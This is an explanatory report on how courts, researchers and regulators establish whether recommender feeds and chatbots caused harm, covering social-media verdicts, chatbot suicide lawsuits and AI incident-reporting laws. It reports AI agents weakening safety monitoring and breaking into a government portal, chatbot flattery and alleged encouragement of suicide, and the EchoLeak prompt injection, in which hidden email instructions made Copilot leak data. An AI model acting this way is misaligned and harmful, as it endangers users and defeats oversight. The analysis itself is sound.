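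Researchers have been able to study X without the company's cooperation. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, compared the ranked and chronological feeds of the same users. It found that 46 per cent of the political posts in the ranked feeds expressed hostility to an opposing group, compared with 38 per cent in the chronological feeds. This comparison tests amplification directly, which no inquiry into Myanmar could do, but it doesn't measure how the posts affected their readers.

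Later that year, Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski and colleagues published *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They built a browser extension that moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in users' feeds. For ten days during the 2024 US campaign, 1,256 people used it. Those who saw fewer such posts became about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more became about 2 points colder. Because the researchers altered only one kind of content, their experiment gives better evidence of what caused the change than switching users between whole feeds does.

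*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler and colleagues, reports a seven-week experiment in 2023 with 4,965 users. Switching people from the chronological to the ranked feed shifted their views on several political questions in a conservative direction, but switching them the other way had no comparable effect. This is probably because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed.

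That asymmetry suggests that reversal is an unreliable test of cause, because a change to a feed may have a lasting effect even if undoing it makes no difference. The asymmetry may also help explain the null result from 2020, since the Facebook users who switched to a chronological feed had spent years building networks under the influence of ranking.

### Small averages and grave harm

None of these experiments studied children, and they mostly measured political attitudes. The closest large test of mood also comes from the 2020 project with Meta. Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) that adults who left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election felt slightly better than those who left for only one week. On a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety, the improvement was 0.06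 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The study tested the effect of using the platforms at all, not the effect of ranking.

An average effect that small is possible even if a few people are severely harmed. Suppose ranking makes one user in 5,000 gravely ill. In an experiment with 10,000 people in each group, the group with the ranked feed would have about two extra cases, too few to distinguish from chance. Even if those two people each lost 50 points on a 100-point wellbeing scale, their group's average would fall by only 0.01 points. At the same rate, ranking would make 20,000 people gravely ill on a platform with 100 million users.

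A slight change in everyone could also produce the same average. If 20 per cent of people score above a cutoff for depressive symptoms, and everyone's score falls by 0.06 standard deviations, about 18 per cent will remain above it. That would matter for public health, but it would not imply that a feed had ever driven a healthy person to self-harm. Researchers can look for a vulnerable group by recruiting people who are already ill, but they cannot ethically give them more of the suspect content.

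Experiments of this kind are therefore at most weak evidence for or against the coroner's conclusion about Molly Russell. They would count against a claim that ranked feeds do large, rapid harm to most adults, but the coroner did not find that.

### The verdict in Los Angeles

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman called K.G.M. in court documents. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) wrote in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* that the case could influence thousands of similar lawsuits.

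*Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), from Los Angeles Superior Court, contained two series of questions for the jury. The first was whether Meta was "negligent in the design or operation of Instagram" and whether that negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." The second, about warnings, began with whether Meta knew, or should have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users would not realise this. The jury then had to consider whether Meta had failed to warn them adequately, whether a reasonable company would have warned them, and whether the failure was a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s harm.

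The jury answered yes to all seven questions. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) opened with the same negligence questions, and the jury answered yes to those too. On every question, ten jurors sided with K.G.M. and two with the companies, according to Good Morning America (2026). California requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case.

California's standard jury instructions define a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would think had contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but need not be the only cause. The verdict is therefore a formal finding of specific causation, which neither the feed experiments nor the UN mission could provide.

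"Design or operation" covers the recommender along with infinite scroll, which loads new posts without end, autoplay, notifications and anything else about how the app works. A juror who blamed the ranking and a juror who blamed the notifications could both have answered yes, so the verdict is not a finding about ranking. It also does not establish how much the platforms contributed to the plaintiff's illness compared with everything else in her life. The jury assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility for the damages to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube, but those figures only divide responsibility between the two companies.

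The damages came to $6 million, half compensatory and half punitive (Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026)). Both companies said they would appeal. Meta told reporters that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", while a Google spokesman said the case misunderstood YouTube, which he called a streaming platform, not a social media site (Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026)). Meta's point about complexity is a fair description of the science but a weaker answer to the verdict, because the jury did not have to find a single cause.

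### New Mexico's two decisions

A day earlier, a Santa Fe jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million after deciding a different question, though news reports often treated the two verdicts as a pair. New Mexico had sued under its consumer protection law, the Unfair Practices Act, and jurors agreed that Meta had made false or misleading statements and taken unconscionable advantage of children's inexperience, according to WTOP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law at trial* (2026).

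To count the violations, jurors had to decide how many people under 18 in the state had used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the alleged risks, or would not have used it if Meta had. This is a but-for test of whether misinformation led children to use the platform, not of whether the platform made anyone ill. KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) reported that jurors settled on 37,500 users and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 per user on each of two counts. The state had asked them to count all 207,800 monthly teenage users. The jury did not explain its figure in court. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict, worked hard to keep people safe and would appeal.

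The second phase, which Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard without a jury, directly addressed harm. On 6 August 2026 he found that Meta's platforms were a cause of, and had substantially contributed to, a youth mental health crisis that amounted to a public nuisance. He ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million for prevention and treatment, bringing the total to $942 million.

His most striking evidence came from Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, who estimated how many young people would not have been ill without social media. They included 26 per cent of those with symptoms of depression and 40 per cent of middle-school pupils with disordered eating. Ward based his estimates on published studies and the state's 2023 school survey, adjusting for the other differences the survey recorded.

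Percentages like these assume that heavy use causes the whole difference in depression between heavy and light users. Suppose 300 of 1,000 heavy users and 200 of 1,000 light users are depressed. On that assumption, heavy use caused 100 of the 500 cases, or 20 per cent. If 50 of those 100 young people turned to their phones because they were already depressed, the true figure is 10 per cent, but a survey that questions everyone once would produce the same results. Adjusting for family circumstances or past abuse does not show whether the depression or the heavy use came first.

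The state's other experts tried to fill that gap. The psychologist Jean Twenge testified that most studies that follow adolescents over time show that social media use leads to depression, and that people in experiments who cut back on it become less lonely and less depressed. Three experts for Meta replied that the research does not definitively establish cause, and a fourth criticised Ward's analysis. Biedscheid rejected their approach as too restrictive and said the evidence should be considered as a whole.

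Meta's experts applied a scientist's standard of proof, while the judge applied a civil court's, under which a claim must be more likely true than not. His general conclusion is defensible on that standard. The precise percentages deserve less confidence, and he wrote that he would have found a nuisance without them. They also cover all social media, whereas only Meta was on trial. He cited Pew figures for 2024 showing that 73 per cent of American teenagers used YouTube daily, 57 per cent used TikTok and 50 per cent used Instagram. He reduced the payment to reflect other companies' share but did not calculate how much of the harm was Meta's.

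The case's best evidence about a recommender concerns the features that suggest accounts to follow or befriend on Instagram and Facebook. An internal Meta document from June 2019 reported that "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens", and in 2020 an employee wrote that one such feature, People You May Know, was responsible for 80 per cent of prohibited contacts between adults and minors. This evidence comes much closer than a survey can to showing how harm came about, because it identifies the component that introduced the adults to the minors.

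Both figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. If teenagers made up 26 per cent of the people recommended to everyone, the system was not steering groomers towards teenagers in particular, though it was still introducing them. If People You May Know produced 80 per cent of all new contacts, its share of the harmful ones would be unsurprising. Neither possibility excuses the introductions, which Meta could have prevented by not recommending children to adults they did not know.

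The judge has now ordered Meta to stop doing that in New Mexico. Comparing reports of exploitation there with reports from other states could help test his finding. But he also barred unknown adults from messaging children and imposed other changes, so a fall in reports could not be attributed to the change in recommendations alone. He made no order about how Meta ranks content. He wrote that the state's proposals were vague and would probably have violated the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

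### The European Commission's findings

The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and to take reasonable steps to reduce them, so regulators do not have to prove that a feed injured anyone. The European Commission has issued three preliminary findings in 2026 on addictive or repetitive design. None is final, and the companies can still contest the evidence.

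The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026) criticised TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender together. The Commission had examined TikTok's internal data and risk assessments, reviewed research and interviewed addiction experts. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). On 10 July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook (NL Times, 2026, *"Addictive design": Instagram & Facebook violating EU rules, says European Commission*). It wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*).

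The third finding, on 6 November, concerns only the recommender. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, that they had deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, analysing about 20,000 with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They concluded that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

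One official said the tests had not needed the exact algorithm, which is right for the claim about repetition. An investigator can give a test account a fixed pattern of behaviour, change one part of it and watch how the feed responds, much as the journalists in Rotterdam changed one trait at a time. The claim that such feeds damage mental health needs evidence from research on people. Outsiders cannot yet judge the tests, because the Commission keeps its methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate".

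TikTok may hold better evidence than any regulator has produced. According to a Bloomberg report that Martin recounts, the company internally reviewed the death of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who killed himself in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The review found that he had been in a control group of about 10 per cent of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects.

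If TikTok assigned that group at random, comparing its members with everyone else would test whether less repetition reduces distress. The comparison would include enough people to detect effects too rare for the academic experiments to find. But as with Ms Jones's diabetes, a difference between the groups would not show whether Nasca himself would have lived if he had been in the other 90 per cent.

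## What have courts been able to decide about chatbots and harm?

A court can hold a company responsible for what its chatbot wrote without learning why the chatbot wrote it, as a small Canadian case about airline tickets shows. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same website stating that the airline did not accept such claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund.

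In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed them a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading and made negligently, that they reasonably relied on it, and that they lost money as a result. A tribunal can decide all of this without knowing how a chatbot works. Moffatt's evidence included a screenshot and emails, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot.

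Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, "including a chatbot". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It applied a but-for test to Moffatt's decision to fly, and accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute knowing that the full fare would apply. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

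Air Canada disputed the size of the discount but offered no figure of its own, so the tribunal drew an adverse inference, meaning it assumed that any figure the airline held would not have helped its case. This is a fair way to settle who pays, but an engineer can't use it to find out what a missing log contained.

It is therefore still unknown where the wrong answer came from. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the chatbot may have used prewritten answers. In that case, an employee had written a wrong answer or failed to update an old one. If the chatbot used a language model, the model may have invented the rule. Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, which fits either explanation.

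### What the Garcia ruling decided

A death is much harder to attribute to a chatbot than the price of a ticket, because the harm also depends on the person's state of mind. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company's app, Character.AI, lets users talk to chatbots that play fictional people. Garcia alleged that Sewell became addicted to the app within a couple of months and that it caused his death.

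In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the defendants asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case, but the judge let most of it go ahead. At that stage, a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. The judge therefore made no finding about what happened to Sewell.

The judge was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, which the First Amendment might have protected. She also ruled that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in the conversations. Garcia could therefore use product liability law to argue that the app should have checked users' ages, but not to argue that a particular sentence was harmful. This distinction gives lawyers more reason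 to investigate the app's features than to find out why the model produced particular words.

The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". That is a but-for claim about several features together, and probably not every feature would meet that test on its own. Garcia complained that the app did not confirm ages, had no way to report problems, imitated human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. The app was rated for children 12 and over, so an age check that only enforced the rating would have let a 14-year-old in. Removing the mannerisms might have made the app less absorbing, but the conversations would still have been possible.

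A trial would also have had to consider the other influences on Sewell. According to the complaint, his therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and believed that social media was causing his problems, but did not know that he was using Character.AI, which his mother later blamed.

No trial took place. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The settlement in principle covered several families' lawsuits. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms and that the court filings contained no admission of liability.

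A company may settle because it expects to lose, or to avoid legal costs, bad publicity or the disclosure of internal documents. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the agreement whether the app contributed to Sewell's death. The early ruling is also a poor guide to how such cases will end. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warned that preliminary wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs "false hope", but he also thought such lawsuits might overwhelm the AI industry.

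### The conversation record in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and advised him on how to do it. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

Adam's family had a detailed record of what the system had shown their child, which Molly Russell's family lacked at the inquest into her death. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reported the lawyers' allegations, based on this record, that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm.

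OpenAI responded in November, telling the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times in the same chats, and that a "full reading" of them showed the chatbot had not caused his death (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)).

Neither count is strong evidence. A message that urges someone to call a helpline also mentions suicide, so the family's count of mentions may include some of the referrals OpenAI counted. ChatGPT's replies also tend to be longer than its users' messages, so it is more likely to use any given word. OpenAI's count is limited too, because a hundred good replies do not cancel the effect of a few dangerous ones. To judge the conversations, a reader would need to see what ChatGPT wrote at the worst moments and how Adam responded.

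The public cannot yet read the whole record. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint quoted selectively and said it had filed the transcripts under seal, so only the court and the parties could read them. OpenAI added in December that the family wanted to keep only a select portion sealed and that the company would follow the court's decision.

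OpenAI also pointed out that Adam had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. This is relevant, just as Ms Jones's age and family history were relevant to her diabetes. But it does not rule out a contribution from ChatGPT, and a person already at risk may be more easily harmed. The claim that the chats show ChatGPT did not cause the death is unsupported, because a transcript cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot.

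### Three separate questions

The two sides often argue as if there were one question of cause. There are at least three, and each needs different evidence.

| Question | Most useful evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model reply as it did? | Reruns of the conversation, internal tests, training records | The company |
| Can such replies worsen a crisis in general? | Controlled studies of people | Researchers, sometimes the company |
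| Did they do so for this person? | Full transcripts, medical records, accounts from family and friends | The family and the company |

A jury could decide that ChatGPT's design contributed to a death without determining which training examples or rewards produced the chatbot's behaviour. Under the "substantial factor" test that the jury applied in K.G.M.'s case, the family would have to connect the design to the death.

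### Why did the model reply as it did?

OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o about two weeks after Adam's death, so it cannot explain his conversations with the chatbot. The late March version, which was reportedly also too flattering, could have affected only about the last two weeks of those conversations.

An engineer could test other explanations by rerunning the recorded conversation many times, as Anthropic did with its agents. The engineer could delete the earlier chats, turn off the memory feature or change the system prompt to see which of the three had made a dangerous reply more likely. OpenAI controls the original model and settings, so the family's lawyers would need its cooperation or a court order.

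Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI could block conversations and did so when people sought copyrighted material, but chose not to when they discussed self-harm. If OpenAI's systems did flag 377 messages, they detected the risk, but the warnings led to no effective action, as with the emails that Knight Capital's staff did not read. Internal documents could establish why OpenAI chose not to block the conversations, but not whether blocking them would have saved Adam, who might have confided in a person instead or turned to another chatbot.

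The lawyers told Arshad that they would prove OpenAI had rushed its chatbot to market. Test reports and emails would be good evidence of a rush, but the lawyers would also have to show that slower testing would have found the fault. That depends on what the tests covered. A year of testing with single questions could fail to reveal how a model behaves after months of conversation with one person.

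OpenAI announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Such tests can measure how often a model replies badly late in a conversation, so they are relevant to the lawyers' claim. But they cannot measure how a reply affects a person, and they apply to later models than the one Adam used.

### Can a chatbot's replies worsen a crisis?

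*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest early experiment on regular chatbot use, but it does not answer this directly. Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

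People assigned to have personal conversations with the chatbot became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but they tended to depend on it less emotionally. The assignment was random, so this is reasonable evidence that the kind of conversation can slightly affect loneliness.

The result relevant to the lawsuits is weaker. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants largely chose how long to chat, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonelier people may have chatted more. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

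Researchers could get closer to establishing cause by asking a randomly chosen group of heavy users to stop using chatbots for a month, as others have done with Facebook. But this would have the same limits as experiments on social media feeds. Researchers could not ethically expose people in a crisis to dangerous replies, and the experiment would probably miss a serious but rare effect.

Company statistics also cannot establish whether chatbots cause harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In February 2026 it reported more than 900 million weekly users, which at the same rate would mean about 1.35 million people. That number gives the company a serious responsibility, but it could arise if ChatGPT made people suicidal, if suicidal people sought it out,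 or if it was helping most of those who did. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to compare ChatGPT users with similar people who do not use it.

Counting deaths runs into the same problem. Suppose that one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year and that ChatGPT has no effect. About 90,000 of its 900 million users would still die by suicide each year, and many would have used it in their last weeks. If it raised the risk by 1 per cent, there would be about 900 more deaths, but no one could detect them from the total alone. The number of lawsuits therefore does not show whether the danger is large or small.

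### Did they do so for this person?

Transcripts are most useful for this question because they can show whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea, whether the user hesitated, and what the chatbot wrote next. If someone wrote that they wanted to tell a parent and the chatbot talked them out of it, that exchange would be much stronger evidence that the chatbot contributed to the harm than any count of words. It would still need support from outside the chat, since people don't tell a chatbot everything happening to them.

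The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026) that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek idea of living well, came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes the chatbot convinced Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer. Mathias also wrote about a flourishing mind on the back of one of his paintings, which suggests that the idea mattered to him. The count alone does not show whether he or ChatGPT introduced the idea, but the order of the messages would.

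The same conversations may also raise two questions of cause. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. A lawsuit in a California state court concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and a federal lawsuit concerns whether it contributed to his suicide. One lawsuit could succeed and the other fail, because a reply that fed a suspicion of his mother need not have made him want to die. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal case, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in it (Daily Journal (2026)).

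### The cases still to be decided

Early in 2026, a California judge agreed to coordinate 12 of the lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen. Lawyers expected 50 or more, in litigation that could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). KQED reported on 1 December that the families did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

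Other companies face similar claims. A North Carolina couple allege, in a case that reached a federal court in California in November 2026, that Google's Gemini drew their 13-year-old daughter into an obsession on a school-issued laptop and coached her in planning suicide (Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*). They also allege that she was healthy beforehand. If that is true, it would rule out one of the alternative explanations that OpenAI has raised in Adam Raine's case, but it would leave others, such as an illness that began at the same time.

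Some of the newest lawsuits may succeed without proof that a chatbot injured anyone in particular. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety while its products were harmful. The states also cite some models' flattery of users as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent. As in New Mexico's first case against Meta, a court could find that a company misled the public without deciding whether its product made a particular child ill.

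A court can also reject a claim without deciding what caused the harm. A woman has sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the judge agrees that OpenAI had no duty, the case could end before anyone examines whether the chatbot's replies influenced the gunman.

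## What records must companies keep and hand over after a failure?

A court can order a company to hand over records only if they still exist, so much of what an inquiry can establish depends on what the company kept beforehand. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered an incident from that January because it had kept the transcript. After the San Antonio crash, no order could have recovered what the Ford had detected, because the module that should have stored that data had saved nothing.

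### What investigators of agents need

Ezell and colleagues identify three kinds of information that help explain incidents involving AI agents. Some questions about cause cannot be answered without this information.

- Activity logs contain what went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including instructions, web pages, written reasoning and actions. Without them, investigators cannot tell whether an agent had read a hidden instruction before it leaked a file.
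- System documentation and access cover the exact model version, its settings, its training and a log of changes. In serious cases investigators may also need to run the model themselves. Without this information, they cannot tell whether a recent update introduced the fault.
- Tool information covers the programs and websites the agent used, its permissions, and the state of each tool before and after. Without it, investigators cannot tell whether an agent that ordered 500 batteries instead of 50 made a mistake at all. If the supplier's shopping basket already held 450 from an earlier session, the agent may have correctly added 50.

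Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak to illustrate the problem. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions and get Copilot to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. The public advisories show that Copilot's filters missed the instructions, but not whether the model mistook them for the user's request or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning. They would also need to rerun the model, because its reasoning can suggest a cause but not confirm it.

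Ezell and colleagues propose that companies include a redacted log with the model version and settings in incident reports, and keep the complete records for investigators who request them. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage rules. If the company's own checks had noticed nothing, the records might already have been deleted when a victim first complained after six weeks. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping records longer where agents do riskier work, such as making purchases.

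These records reveal little about why managers released a faulty system. Sidhu and colleagues would also preserve records of approvals, safeguards and the risks a company had assumed. Such records could show whether Cruise had known that its taxis might drive off after hitting someone.

### What the law requires

The main rules in force or due soon differ most in whether anyone must explain the failure.

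| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who sees the information | Causal analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm linked to a high-risk AI system | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authorities, European Commission | Company must investigate |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious harm or cybersecurity breach linked to one of the most capable models | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days; final report within 60 days of resolution | EU AI Office, national authorities | Root cause analysis |
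| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | State emergency office, or another suitable authority if urgent | Notice only |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours | New state office | Notice only |
| US crash-reporting order | Serious crash with automation in use in the previous 30 seconds | 5 days | NHTSA; public in part | Notice only |
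| EU vehicle recorder rules | Crash | No report due | Authorities that study accidents | None |
| EU Digital Services Act, researcher access | Approved research proposal | Set in each request | Approved researchers | Researchers do their own |

### The EU AI Act and its postponement

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act makes reporting depend partly on cause. A company must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the harm, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a connection, and within 10 days. It may send an incomplete report first. The company therefore makes the first judgement about cause, and it may be slow to suspect its own product.

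The company must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule protects evidence that is lost when engineers rebuild a system, as xAI did after Grok's antisemitic posts. But the company only has to give notice, and Article 73 does not expressly require it to save a working copy of the old version.

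The act's rules on logging would help investigators more, but they do not yet apply. They require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

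Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A city could therefore run a welfare model like Rotterdam's for several more years before these duties applied.

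Even six months of logs may not be enough. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, and Molly Russell's inquest ended almost five years after her death.

Article 73 also does not cover cars, which have their own EU safety laws. The 2026 regulation excluded machinery too, and requires the European Commission to write matching rules for it by August 2028. The Commission published a draft explanation of Article 73 for comment in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The final guidance was due in August 2025, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* still listed it as unpublished after May 2026.

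### The rule that requires a root cause

The code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU AI Act contains the most demanding rule on cause. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. Whether or not they sign, the act itself requires makers of the most capable models to document and report serious incidents.

A signatory's first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the model involved. The root cause analysis can come later, but it must describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs, any safeguards that failed and other contributing factors. The company updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and must keep the documentation for at least five years.

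"Resolved" means the company has taken corrective measures, which it can do without knowing the cause. OpenAI ended the worst of GPT-4o's flattery by restoring an older model, but its explanation a few days later was still an "early assessment". Under the code, a company in that position would have 60 days to finish its analysis, which is enough for many reruns but perhaps not for retraining a large model several times to test each suspected change.

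The code also requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches to the AI Office within five days. This would apply if an agent broke into a government portal in the EU, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia, and the breach was serious enough. The Office does not have to publish the reports.

The 2026 regulation also strengthened the AI Office's powers over the AI systems it supervises. The Office can order a company to provide access to a system, explain how it works and retain relevant data. Its inspectors can copy records, question staff and seal premises. These powers resemble those of an accident board, but the Office may use the information only to enforce the act. It publishes its decisions on violations, but those decisions need not explain an incident.

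### California and New York

California's law, in force since January 2026, covers far fewer events. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
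- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- dangerous deception of a developer by its own model, outside a test designed to provoke this.

Almost none of the incidents described so far would qualify. The false tip to the Philadelphia police injured nobody, and the death of a user after long conversations with a chatbot does not clearly fit any of the four. The closest case may be the one OpenAI disclosed, in which agents weakened its safety monitoring, but that would count only if the agents had used deception and materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

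A developer must give the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether the model was in internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. It may amend the report later but doesn't have to explain the cause. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and companies may have material they call trade secrets removed before legislators see the reports. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary of anonymous, combined information. In a year with only two or three incidents, the summary could leave out almost everything that would help another company avoid the same fault.

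New York's RAISE Act will require much the same information, as IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, explains. An earlier version tied reporting to 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the law closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The main difference is the deadline. New York allows 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

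A company can report a failure within three days but usually can't find the cause that quickly. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the bug that made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning. New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so it could ask for a second report on the cause.

The agreement behind the amendments also lets a developer describe the limits of its own knowledge when someone else has modified its model, according to the governor's memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). That is reasonable, but the law would need to place matching duties on whoever modified the model to fill the gap in knowledge.

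### Cars and online platforms

In June 2025, NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order, giving companies five days instead of one to report a serious crash. They no longer have to report a crash involving partial automation just because a vehicle needed towing. Driverless car companies must also file monthly reports on less serious crashes. NHTSA publishes the data, but companies can ask it to withhold their written account of the crash, which is often the only part that could help a reader work out what went wrong.

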